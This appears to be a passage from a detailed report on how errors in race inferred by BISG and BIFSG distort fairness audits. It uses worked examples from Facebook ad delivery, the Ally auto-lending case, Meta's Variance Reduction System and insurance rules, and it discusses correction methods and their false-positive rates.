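Users' reactions do not explain all of this skew. Ali and colleagues also ran ads whose images were 98% transparent, so people saw a white square. Among all American users, the audience for ads with hidden images of stereotypically male subjects was still about 60% men, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female ones. Software on the platform must have been classifying the images.

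### How auditors find out the race of viewers

Facebook's reports break viewers down by region but not by race, so Ali and colleagues used region as a proxy for race. They used voter records from North Carolina, which asks for race at registration. Most Southern states do the same, but many other states don't, according to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023).

The researchers divided the state's largest television markets into two sets and chose voters of only one race from each:

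| | Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Charlotte, Greensboro and two other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Audience A | 400,000 White voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Audience B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 White voters |

Everyone in audience A from Raleigh–Durham is White, so if Facebook reports 300 viewers there, the auditor counts 300 White viewers. Someone on the Raleigh list who sees the ad while visiting Charlotte is counted as Black, so even an audit with recorded race has a few wrong labels. About 10% of deliveries went to people outside all of the study's markets, and the researchers could not determine their race.

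Region can also distort the comparison. If people in Charlotte are more interested in luxury rentals than people in Wilmington, whatever their race, an audit with audience A alone would find a racial skew. Ali and colleagues therefore ran each housing ad to both audiences, so that regional differences would cancel out. They ran the job and music ads only to a larger audience laid out like A, so the skews measured for those ads could partly reflect regional differences.

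In a state whose voter file omits race, the auditor can label people with BISG and build the lists in the same way, taking people labelled Black from one set of markets and people labelled White from the other. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had this design in mind. The design needs hard labels because each person is either on a region's list or not. The auditor also cannot use the weighted estimator afterwards, since the platform returns only totals.

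### A model of delivery with wrong labels

The model describes delivery with two numbers. R is the base delivery rate, the chance that a person in the audience sees an ad that the algorithm treats neutrally. S is the skew parameter, which changes that chance for the first of the paired ads:

- A Black person sees the first ad with probability R × S.
- Anyone else sees it with probability R × (2 − S).
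- Everyone sees the second ad with probability R.

S = 1 means no skew, and S below 1 means that the first ad reaches fewer Black people. If the audience really is half Black and half White, Black people make up S ÷ 2 of the first ad's viewers and half of the second ad's. The true skew is then (1 − S) ÷ 2, which is 6.5 percentage points when S = 0.87.

The chance of seeing an ad depends only on a person's true race, so a Black person whom BISG labels White is exactly as likely to see the ad as one whom it labels Black. Among people of the same true race, the labelling error is therefore independent of whether they see the ad.

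The first theorem covers the case S = 1, in which everyone has the same chance of seeing either ad. It then makes no difference who is in which labelled group, so the auditor finds no skew, on average, however many labels are wrong. The errors may leave far fewer Black people in the audience than the auditor intended, but that affects both ads equally.

In their second theorem, Imana and colleagues proved that the measured skew is smaller than the true skew for every other value of S, because each labelled group contains people whom the algorithm treats in the opposite way. They had expected that errors could exaggerate skew as well as hide it, but changed their minds after working through examples.

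They state the result as an inequality, but their equations also give the exact size. Let F be the share of people labelled Black who are not Black, and G the share of people labelled White who are Black. Then

measured skew = true skew × (1 − F − G) ÷ (1 + (1 − S)(F − G))

The numerator is the attenuation factor from the formula for approval rates, and the denominator is close to 1 unless the skew is large. The theorem therefore extends the result for independent error to paired ads, where it holds for the same reason.

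### One audit worked through

Imana and colleagues measured BISG's errors on 100,000 North Carolina voters, labelling everyone whose top probability passed 50%. With those error rates, an audience of 15,000 people labelled Black and 15,000 labelled White would contain:

| | Actually Black | Actually White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 7,466 | 7,090 | 444 |
| Labelled White | 2,156 | 12,369 | 476 |

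F is 50.2% and G is 14.4%. The auditor believes that half the audience is Black, but the real share is about a third.

Let R be 6.5% and S 0.87. The second ad reaches 6.5% of everyone, or 975 people with each label. The first ad reaches 5.655% of Black people and 7.345% of everyone else:

- labelled Black: 7,466 × 5.655% + 7,534 × 7.345% = 976
- labelled White: 2,156 × 5.655% + 12,844 × 7.345% = 1,065

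People labelled Black make up 47.8% of the first ad's viewers and 50% of the second's, so the auditor measures a skew of 2.2 points, when the true skew is 6.5 points. The number of viewers labelled Black is nearly the same for both ads (976 and 975) because deliveries fell 13% for half of that group and rose 13% for the other half. Almost all of the measured skew comes from the people labelled White.

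To decide whether a skew could be chance, the auditor divides it by its standard error:

Z = skew ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the share of Black viewers across both ads combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers of each ad. Imana and colleagues count a skew as real if Z is above 1.64, which should happen by chance in 5% of audits where there is no skew.

| Audience | First ad, Black and White viewers | Second ad, Black and White viewers | Skew | Z |
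|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded race | 848 and 1,102 | 975 and 975 | 6.5 points | 4.07 |
| Inferred race | 976 and 1,065 | 975 and 975 | 2.2 points | 1.39 |
| Inferred race, corrected | 544 and 1,429 | 625 and 1,265 | 5.5 points | 3.73 |

With recorded race the auditor would easily detect the skew, and with inferred race would miss it. The last row applies the correction.

### Solving for R and S

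The auditor doesn't know R or S, but the platform's report gives two counts for the first ad, which is enough to find both. Write x for the rate at which Black people see the ad and y for everyone else's rate. Then

7,466x + 7,534y = 976

2,156x + 12,844y = 1,065

The solution is x = 5.66% and y = 7.34%. Their average, R, is 6.5%, and S = x ÷ R = 0.87. The auditor can then estimate that 544 of the 9,622 Black people in the audience (5.66%) and 1,429 of the 19,459 White people (7.34%) saw the ad. The correction leaves out people of other races. Imana and colleagues write it as a series of error rates for the people who saw each ad, which gives the same result.

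The corrected skew is 5.5 points rather than 6.5 because the audience is only a third Black, and the same cut in delivery changes a smaller share by fewer points. The estimate of S is correct, so an auditor could calculate the skew for a balanced audience as (1 − S) ÷ 2.

The equations require error rates for the audience being audited. Imana and colleagues tell auditors to measure these rates on that same audience, or at least to measure them again for each location. But auditors infer race because the local voter file doesn't record it, so they have no recorded race to check the inferences against. Error rates from North Carolina could be badly wrong for a state with a different racial make-up.

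Matching also changes the error rates. If Black people on the list matched to an account 72% as often as everyone else, a balanced list would become the 42:58 split that Imana, Shen and colleagues estimated. The FDR of the label "Black" would then rise from 50% on the auditor's list to 58% among the people who could see the ad.

### How large a skew the errors can hide

Imana and colleagues simulated audits with different audience sizes, BISG cutoffs and values of S, keeping R at 6.5%. For each combination, they looked for skews that an audit with recorded race would detect but an uncorrected audit with inferred race would miss. The table gives the ranges of these skews, converted from values of S to percentage points of true skew.

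| Audience | Cutoff 50% | Cutoff 70% | Cutoff 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 to 13.5 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 |
| 30,000 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 4 |
| 60,000 | 1.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 150,000 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

With 30,000 people and a 50% cutoff, the audit misses true skews between 2.5 and 7.5 points, including the 6.5-point skew in the worked case. A 70% cutoff would detect that skew. In the simulations, the corrected audit detected the skews that the uncorrected audit missed.

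Errors of this size matter little when detecting skew in the most stereotyped ads. A 32-point skew against Black users would shrink to about 9 points, which an audience of 30,000 would still be large enough to detect. The errors are a problem for subtler comparisons, such as between two ads for similar jobs.

Imana and colleagues recommend a high cutoff if it leaves the auditor enough people to choose from. A high cutoff also changes who those people are, which distorted the gaps in the mortgage data. The simulations could not show this effect because the model treats all Black people alike.

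### The correction also enlarges chance differences

The corrected Z of 3.73 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test treats the corrected counts as if the platform had reported them. They are estimates, and chance affects them much more than it affects the original counts. Imana and colleagues do not calculate how often this produces a false alarm, but the rate can be derived from their formulas.

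Solving the two equations for any pair of counts gives

corrected Black viewers = 1.55 × labelled Black − 0.91 × labelled White

corrected White viewers = 1.82 × labelled White − 0.53 × labelled Black

If neither ad is skewed, each should reach 975 people with each label, but the counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √975, or 31. If 31 more people labelled Black happen to see an ad, the correction adds 48 Black viewers and removes 16 White ones. The correction treats chance differences and real ones the same way, so it enlarges both.

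The skew between two neutral ads then varies as follows:

| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the skew, by chance alone | 1.6 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error that the Z-test uses | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Chance that Z exceeds 1.64 | 5% | 26% |

The test's standard error matches the real variation in the uncorrected counts but is too small by a factor of 2.6 for the corrected counts, because the test calculates it as if the corrected figures, 625 Black and 1,265 White viewers, were an ordinary sample. Z then has a standard deviation of 2.6 instead of 1, so it exceeds 1.64 in 26% of audits, as often as an ordinary Z would exceed 0.63.

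A small difference in delivery can cause a false alarm. Suppose one neutral ad reaches 975 people labelled Black and 975 labelled White, and the other reaches 955 labelled Black and 995 labelled White. The uncorrected skew is 1 point, with a Z of 0.6. The correction raises the skew to 2.6 points and Z to 1.7, so the auditor reports discrimination.

A larger audience leaves the rate at 26% because it reduces the real variation and the test's standard error in the same proportion. The rate depends mainly on the attenuation factor, here 0.35, because the correction effectively divides by it.

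With the right standard error, the corrected skew in the worked case has a Z of 5.5 ÷ 4.0, or about 1.4, the same as before the correction. The correction gives a better estimate of the skew's size but adds no evidence that the skew exists. It raises the chance of detecting the 6.5-point skew from about 40% to 78%, but an auditor who left the counts uncorrected and lowered the Z threshold from 1.64 to 0.63 would get nearly the same detections and false alarms.

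These figures assume that the auditor solves for R and S separately for each ad. Because the model assumes the second ad is neutral, an auditor can instead keep the original error rates for that ad's audience. This lowers the false-positive rate to about 19%, but it creates a worse problem when match rates differ by race. If Black people match to accounts 72% as often as others, two neutral ads would each reach about 841 people labelled Black and 936 labelled White. The correction would treat the shortfall as skew in the first ad but not in the second, and the auditor would find a skew of 5.7 points with a Z of 3.7. Auditors pair ads to cancel such differences, but this works only if they correct both ads in the same way.

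Imana and colleagues state that their method "models only the expected inference error and does not capture variance", and leave variance to future work. They mention uncertainty about the error rates in particular, but the 26% arises even when the auditor knows those rates exactly. The simulations seem to use average counts with no random variation, so they could hardly have revealed this problem. For audiences of 10,000 and 30,000 at the 50% cutoff, the formulas for average counts reproduce the published ranges.

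### When delivery follows neighbourhood

Both theorems assume that delivery responds to a person's true race. If delivery responds to something that also affects the label, the errors are outcome-related and an audit can overstate the skew.

The earlier example of a town with two neighbourhoods now has 15,000 people in each, one 70% White and the other 70% Black. Labelling people by neighbourhood makes F and G both 30%. The town is half Black, which makes the true skew easy to calculate. In each row of the table, the second ad reaches 6.5% of everyone, and the rows differ only in how the algorithm delivers the first ad.

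| Delivery of the first ad | True skew | Measured skew | Corrected skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| By race: 5.655% of Black people, 7.345% of White people | 6.5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| By neighbourhood: 5.655% in the mostly Black one, 7.345% in the mostly White one | 2.6 | 6.5 | 16.3 |
| By neighbourhood, but favouring Black people within each | 0 | 6.5 | 16.2 |

The top row follows the model, and the correction works. In the middle row, the algorithm delivers the ad based only on where people live. The 4,500 Black people in the mostly White neighbourhood see the ad as often as their White neighbours do, so the true skew is only 2.6 points. The auditor labels those 4,500 people White and measures a skew of 6.5 points. The correction is based on the assumption that errors shrink the skew, so it raises this figure to 16.3 points, more than six times the true skew.

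The bottom row also contradicts the first theorem. In the mostly Black neighbourhood, the ad reaches 5.1% of White people and 5.9% of Black people. In the mostly White neighbourhood, it reaches 7.1% of White people and 7.9% of Black people. The overall rate is 6.5% for each group, so there is no racial skew, yet the audit finds a skew of 6.5 points. The theorem remains valid for its own model, in which S = 1 gives everyone the same chance of seeing the ad, but an algorithm can reach both races at the same overall rate without giving every person the same chance.

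Running the ads to two audiences with the regions swapped would not solve this, because the swap cancels only the differences between Raleigh and Charlotte. Within each city, people BISG labels Black still tend to live in neighbourhoods with more Black residents than the neighbourhoods of people it labels White.

Meta, which owns Facebook, reports that its delivery decisions use a summary of each user built from all its data, and it does not feed BISG results into that summary. Imana and colleagues argue that delivery should therefore follow true race, because such detailed data on behaviour probably track race more closely than a surname and address do. This is plausible and makes the purely geographic case in the middle row unlikely. But the errors become outcome-related even if delivery depends only partly on neighbourhood. People who live near each other tend to have similar incomes,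 shop in similar places and click on similar ads, so Meta's summary of a Black user in a wealthy White suburb may resemble those of the neighbours more than those of other Black users.

Ad delivery probably falls somewhere between the model and the North Carolina insurance data, where premiums depended directly on ZIP code and the audit overstated the gap. An auditor could check this in North Carolina by running the same paired ads to two audiences, one built from recorded race and one from race inferred with BISG. Imana and colleagues tested their method only in simulations. They leave tests with real ads to future work, along with the possible link between delivery and labelling errors.

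### Why half of the "Black" labels were wrong

The worked case depends heavily on the 50% FDR for people labelled Black, but Xin and colleagues found an FDR of 26% in the same state's voter file. The two studies' FDRs for people labelled White were much closer, at 18% and 14%.

Xin and colleagues used BIFSG. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* also relied mainly on BIFSG and reported a false discovery rate of 23% for North Carolina, though it correctly labeled only 30% of Black voters. BIFSG's use of first names probably explains part of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. A method with less information should assign a high probability of being Black to fewer people, but the share of those people who are Black should still match the probabilities.

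Imana and colleagues assigned a BISG label only if its probability was at least 50%. This should have made their labels more accurate than those of Xin and colleagues, who gave each voter the most probable label even if its probability was low. If BISG's probabilities were calibrated, the FDR for people labelled Black would have been below 50%, and at most 30% with the 70% cutoff. But with the 70% cutoff, White people alone made up 38% of those labelled Black, so BISG was seriously overconfident about who was Black in this sample.

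A difference in racial make-up would not be enough either. Black voters were 23% of Xin and colleagues' data. With the same error rates, a population that was 20% Black would have an FDR of 30% instead of 26%. The FDR would reach 50% only if the Black share fell below 10%. That is impossible here, because 14% of even the people labelled White were Black.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* found that BIFSG tends to overestimate the probability that a voter is Black, though it describes the probabilities as otherwise well calibrated. One possible cause is that census tables count all residents, while voter files contain only registered voters. If White residents of a mixed neighbourhood register at higher rates than Black residents, the White share of voters there is higher than the share in the tables. An error this large could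 also come from the inputs, such as outdated census tables or a coarse measure of location.

With the error rates from Xin and colleagues' data, the attenuation factor is 0.63 instead of 0.35. The auditor in the worked case would then measure a skew of 4.0 points with a Z of 2.5, enough to detect it without any correction. The correction would still have a false-positive rate of about 14%, nearly three times what it should be.

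## Regulators and companies that measure with inferred race

A car lender paid $98 million over racial gaps that the government measured with BISG, and Meta changed how it delivers housing ads to meet targets that also depend on BISG. In both cases the records did not include people's race, so nobody could compare the measured gaps with the true ones.

### The Ally case

Ally bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It set a minimum interest rate for each borrower, let the dealer add a markup, and gave the dealer part of the extra revenue. The CFPB and the Justice Department used BISG to infer the borrowers' race. In December 2013, they alleged that Black borrowers paid 0.29 percentage points more in markup than White borrowers, Asian borrowers 0.22 points more, and Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more.

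The government accused Ally of disparate impact, not intentional discrimination. Under this theory, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately and the company cannot justify it. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation to about 235,000 borrowers, roughly $340 each, and an $18 million penalty. Xin and colleagues note that related cases against other car lenders followed until 2016.

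The lenders objected mainly that BISG overstated the harm. Total harm depends on the size of the gap and the number of borrowers affected, and BISG can get either wrong. If it overstated the gap by 29%, as BIFSG did for Black drivers in the insurance data, and the number of Black borrowers by 10%, the estimated harm would be 42% too high. If the errors were instead independent and shrank the gap by a third, with the count correct, the estimate would be a third too low.

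Baines and Courchane's study for the lenders' trade association supported the objection, but it used mortgage data. The result could differ for dealer markups, depending on whether they varied mainly between neighbourhoods or between Black and White customers from the same neighbourhood. It was impossible to tell which from Ally's records. Because Ally settled, no court had to decide whether BISG had measured the gap accurately.

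The CFPB defended BISG mainly in its 2014 report *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The bureau tested BISG on mortgage applications with recorded race and found that it predicted applicants' race better than surname or address alone. Appel and colleagues recommend the report's technical appendix as a thorough description of BISG.

That was a good answer to anyone proposing a simpler method, but it did not answer the lenders, because a method can identify people's race more accurately and still measure a racial gap less accurately, as BIFSG did in the Paycheck Protection Program data.

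### Whether lending regulators still use it

By December 2026 most federal lending regulators had stopped pursuing the kind of case where they had relied on BISG. The change began in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

That month, a CFPB memo on the bureau's priorities ruled out bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". The bureau would pursue only proven, intentional racial discrimination with identified victims. BISG cannot identify victims, because a 72% probability of being Black does not establish that an overcharged borrower is Black.

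The CFPB also dropped every part of its open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, and terminated orders based on it, according to the *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*. The CFPB's *2025 enforcement lookback* reports that the bureau closed about 40% of its pending investigations under its new priorities, though many of those had nothing to do with race.

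Other regulators have gone most of the way with it:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025. In *Fair Lending: Removing References to Disparate Impact* (OCC, 2025), it tells examiners not to request or review a bank's own disparate-impact analysis. They still search mortgage data for disparate treatment, meaning that a lender treated people differently because of their race.
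- The National Credit Union Administration now looks for overt discrimination and compares how lenders treated similar applicants, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates from the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar*.
- The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate-impact enforcement in August 2026, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported.
- The Federal Reserve has changed least. At the December 2025 webinar that Cooley describes, it said that its examiners still look for pricing disparities and for redlining, the practice of avoiding minority neighbourhoods.

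The OCC and the Federal Reserve can examine mortgages without BISG, but they would have to infer borrowers' race to examine car loans and credit cards. Neither the OCC's bulletin nor Cooley's summary mentions doing so.

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, and the new version took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The new version states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The bureau argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race but contains no wording about the effects of a lender's actions. Opponents replied that Congress had expected courts to look at effects, and cited a 1976 Senate report that says so, but the bureau gave more weight to the wording of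 the Act.

The Ally dispute came up again in the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal. One industry commenter cited the bureau's allegations against car lenders as an abuse of disparate impact. Consumer groups said they particularly needed disparate impact for car loans arranged through dealers, because intent is so hard to prove in that market.

The rule leaves the legal status of inferred race somewhat unclear. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking criterion, such as ZIP code, as a stand-in for race when deciding whom to lend to. Inferring race afterwards to check the results is different, and some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may continue doing it. The bureau declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it could not interpret other laws for them. It also refused to declare that statistical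 imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and left that question to the courts.

Lenders therefore face no new ban on using BISG, but they also have no explicit permission. They may be more nervous about acting on the results. The bureau argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which it considers a constitutional problem.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in 2015, but it covers only housing and home loans. So the new rule ends disparate-impact regulation of car loans and credit cards, the types of credit for which regulators needed BISG.

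State law may keep such evidence in use. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The mortgage industry is asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders to make race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

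The federal rule is also being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case. If the plaintiffs win, the effects test could return to Regulation B, although the CFPB could still choose not to enforce it.

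### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads after audits such as the one by Ali and colleagues found that its algorithm skewed ad delivery by race and gender. Meta agreed in a 2022 settlement to build the Variance Reduction System. Imana and colleagues report that Meta introduced the system for housing ads in January 2023 and for job and credit ads later that year.

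The system works in a loop:

1. Meta runs the ad until enough people have seen it to measure its audience.
2. It uses BISG to estimate the racial make-up of those viewers, and adds random noise to the totals.
3. It compares the result with the eligible audience, the people whom the advertiser's targeting allows to see the ad. The settlement calls the difference "variance".
4. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (a method in which software learns from rewards) raises or lowers the ad's chances in later auctions, depending on the user.
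5. Meta measures the audience again, and repeats the process while the ad runs.

The noise protects privacy by making it hard to work out one person's inferred race from a change in the totals. It is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so it makes the measurement less precise without biasing it. Noise that typically moves a count by 30 people amounts to 3 percentage points for an ad with 1,000 viewers, but only 0.03 points for one with 100,000. BISG's errors don't shrink in this way as the audience grows.

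Meta's targets for the end of 2023 were to keep variance at or below 10% for 81.0% of housing ads when measured by estimated race, and for 91.7% when measured by sex. An outside firm, Guidehouse, reviews its compliance. But because the racial target uses estimated race, Meta could meet it and Guidehouse could confirm this without anyone learning how many Black users saw the ads. Meta acknowledges that BISG mislabels people, but Imana and colleagues found it unclear whether the system allows for these errors.

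Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system independently by running real ads to audiences built from voter records. They found that it reduces variance but also raises the advertiser's cost for each person reached, so the same budget reaches fewer people. They criticise the settlement for counting how often an ad appears instead of how many individuals see it, and for allowing Meta to equalise access by reducing it.

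The settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026. Unless it was extended, Meta no longer has to meet these targets, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to its housing ads.

### Closing the measured gap but not the true one

An ad system designed to reduce the gap between inferred racial groups can meet its target and still leave most of the true gap. Whether most of the true gap remains depends on whose chances of seeing the ad the system changes.

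If delivery follows true race both before and after the adjustment, the measured gap reaches zero only when the true gap does.

Suppose the system instead raises delivery to the people whom BISG labels Black. In the worked example from the previous section, the algorithm showed the ad to 5.655% of Black people and 7.345% of everyone else. Showing it 9% more often to everyone labelled Black produces this result:

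| | Eligible audience | Viewers before the adjustment | Viewers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 50% | 47.8% | 50% |
| Actually Black | 32.1% | 26.7% | 27.4% |

The adjustment eliminates the measured gap but reduces the true shortfall of Black viewers only from 5.4 points to 4.7. Half of the people it benefits are not Black, and it does nothing for the 2,156 Black people labelled White.

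This is an extreme case, because Meta says it does not feed BISG results for individuals into its delivery decisions. But it evaluates the controller with a BISG measurement, so the controller learns to do whatever changes that measurement most. BISG will probably label a Black user in a mostly White neighbourhood as White, so showing that user an ad improves the measured figure less than showing it to a Black user in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Greenwald and colleagues found that lenders evaluated with BISG would have a similar incentive.

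A tolerance of 10 points also allows a true gap larger than 10 points. If delivery in the same audience follows true race, an ad with a measured variance of exactly 10 points would have a true variance of about 25 points, and would reach Black people at about a sixth of the rate for everyone else. The labels in this example are unusually inaccurate. If half the audience were again labelled Black but the error rates were closer to those that Xin and colleagues found among Black and White voters, the same measured variance would correspond to a true variance of about 15 points, and Black people would see the ad about half as often as others.

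### LinkedIn and Airbnb

LinkedIn asks members to report their demographic details, but many don't. It infers age from graduation dates and gender from first names, and Imana and colleagues note that it does not disclose how. Someone who finished a first degree at 40 could appear nearly 20 years too young, and late graduates may well have different careers from other people their age, so this error is probably related to the outcome being measured. LinkedIn has published more about how it estimates race. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* describes how it combines BISG with a small survey in which members state their race, and adds noise to protect their privacy. LinkedIn can check its estimates against the survey answers, but only for members who chose to respond.

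To learn whether hosts turn guests away because of their race, Airbnb has people judge guests' race from their names and photographs, as Imana and colleagues describe. It uses only these because they are all that hosts see. Airbnb reported that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as White. A label is wrong for this purpose if it differs from the host's perception, even if it matches the guest's own description, since the host presumably judges from the same photograph. If such errors are unrelated to the host's decision, the true gap is somewhat larger than 2.7 points.

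### Insurance rules in Colorado and New York

Insurance regulators have been moving towards using inferred race, while federal lending regulators have been moving away from it. According to Xin and colleagues, insurance regulators in Colorado and New York expressly contemplate its use, Colorado in its draft testing rule and New York in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7.

Colorado's draft rule would require life insurers to infer race with BIFSG and then compare approvals and premiums. It was written under a 2021 law against unfair discrimination in insurers' use of outside data. An insurer would have to investigate further if a group's approval rate differed from that of White applicants by a statistically significant 5 percentage points or more. The draft does not adjust that threshold for labelling errors. With the error rates from the North Carolina voter file, and if the errors were independent,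 a true gap would have to reach 8.3 points to be measured as 5. If the errors instead overstated the gap by 29%, as they did for Black drivers' premiums, a true gap of 3.9 points would be measured as 5.

New York's 2024 circular is less prescriptive. It lets insurers use the data they already have or infer a customer's group by an accepted statistical method, and largely leaves the handling of error to them. One measure it suggests is the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, which mislabelling also distorts. If an insurer accepts 60% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants, the true ratio is 0.83. With independent errors at the North Carolina rates, the insurer would measure 0.90 and might conclude it had little to investigate.

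### What these programmes can reveal about error

A regulator or company that never learns anyone's true race learns very little about the errors in inferred race, even after using it for years. Ally's payment did not show that the estimated gap was correct. At Meta, the variance could fall because ad delivery became fairer or because the adjustments matched the inferred labels more closely.

Asking some people for their race would help, but a small survey may not be enough. Suppose a lender surveys 1,000 borrowers and 120 say they are Black. If BIFSG identifies 65% of them, as it did in North Carolina, the lender can compare 78 correctly labelled Black borrowers with 42 whom the method missed. With approval rates around 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of 19 percentage points between the two groups. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, a difference of 17 points doubled the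 measured gap.

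## Correction methods that use individual records

If a lender surveys some of its borrowers about their race, it can estimate how often it infers race incorrectly for each group and use those error rates to correct the gap measured across all borrowers. Other methods need no survey but rely on an extra assumption about names, neighbourhoods or labelling tools. All of these methods require the auditor to have a record of each person's outcome and the information used to infer their race.

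### Inverting an error table

Take the earlier example of 200 applicants, 50 of them Black and 150 White. The method labels 60% of the Black applicants "Black", and also 6.7% of the White ones. Suppose the auditor knows these two rates. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, give a formula that turns the share of people labelled Black into the share who are Black:

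true share = (labelled share − r₀) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ is the share of Black people the method labels Black (60%), and r₀ is the share of White people it labels Black (6.7%). The auditor uses the formula once for the approved applicants and once for the rejected ones.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 115 | 85 |
| Labelled Black | 21 (18.3%) | 19 (22.4%) |
| Estimated share who are Black | 21.7% | 29.4% |
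| Estimated number who are Black | 25 | 25 |

The lender therefore approved 25 of the 50 Black applicants and 90 of the 150 White applicants. The measured gap was 6.25 points, and the correction recovers the true gap of 10 points. With more than two groups, the auditor solves one equation per group. The corrections for rankings and paired ads in earlier sections are versions of the same calculation.

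A change in the applicants' racial mix alters the FDR but does not by itself alter r₁ or r₀, because each of these rates describes people of a single race. The two rates can still differ between places, because BISG's labels depend on the neighbourhood's racial make-up.

Using one error table for everyone gives the correct result only if the error is independent. In an earlier version of this example, the lender approved 12 of the 20 mislabelled Black applicants instead of 10, and the measured gap was 12.5 points. The correction raises the gap to 20 points, twice its true size. It also turns the measured gap of 100 points in the town of two neighbourhoods into an impossible 250.

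The auditor can avoid this by using separate error tables for approved and rejected applicants. In the 12.5-point case, the method labels 52% of the approved Black applicants correctly and 68% of the rejected ones. Correcting each set of applicants with its own rate gives a gap of exactly 10 points. But to learn those rates, the auditor needs self-reported race from enough approved applicants and enough rejected ones.

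As in the ad audits, correcting with a table of error rates enlarges chance differences along with real ones, even when the error rates are accurate. The next table assumes two groups of equal size, 1,000 people with each label, approval rates near 50% and error rates that the auditor knows exactly.

| Share of each group mislabelled | A true gap of 10 points is measured as | Standard error after correction | Sample needed to match perfect labels |
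|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 2.2 points | 1 times as large |
| 10% | 8 points | 2.8 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 6 points | 3.7 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 4 points | 5.6 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2 points | 11.2 points | 25 times |

Errors in the table make this worse. If the auditor estimated the 40% error rates from 100 people in each group, the estimated factor could easily be 0.13 or 0.27 when the true value is 0.2. The correction would then turn a measured gap of 2 points into anything from 7 to 15 points.

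### Finding the range of possible gaps

An auditor without self-reported race can still work out which gaps are consistent with the data, an approach statisticians call partial identification. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) studied the usual situation, in which one dataset links names and addresses to decisions and another links them to race, but no dataset links race to decisions. They showed that these data generally do not determine the exact gap, and derived upper and lower bounds for it.

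The town in the earlier example shows how the bounds work. The auditor knows each neighbourhood's make-up and how many people the lender approved there, but not which people it approved. In the high-income neighbourhood, 70 of the 100 residents belong to group a, and the lender approved 73 people. At most 30 of those 73 can belong to group b, so at least 43 belong to group a. At most, all 70 members of group a were approved.

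| Neighbourhood | Members of group a | Approved | Fewest approved from a | Most approved from a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 of 100 | 73 | 43 | 70 |
| Low-income | 30 of 100 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Whole town | 100 of 200 | 100 | 43 | 97 |

For the lender that favours group b within each neighbourhood, the gap could be anything from 14 points in favour of b to 94 points in favour of group a. The true gap is 10 points in favour of a.

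The range shrinks when names and addresses predict either the decision or the group more closely. For the lender that approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the bounds meet at the true gap of 40 points. Even accurate predictions of the group can still leave a wide range. Suppose names and addresses sort people into two equal sets, one 95% group a and the other 95% group b, and the lender approves 60% of the first set and 50% of the second. The gap could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

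The bounds require no assumption about the labelling errors, but they do require both datasets to describe the same population. Census tables and a lender's records may describe different populations.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, measured how wide such ranges tend to be. In their example, a bank knows its customers' savings and occupations, while public data link occupation to ethnicity. They reduced each characteristic to two values, giving eight possible combinations. The two datasets fix all but two of the unknown quantities, so the researchers tried 100 values of each and calculated the gap for every pair that the data allowed.

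In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap, even though the two datasets disagreed about the shared characteristic in most cases. But the ranges were 57 points wide on average. The average of all the possible gaps had a mean error of 0.2 points across all the simulations, but it was typically off by about 15 points in individual cases, so an auditor should not report it as an estimate.

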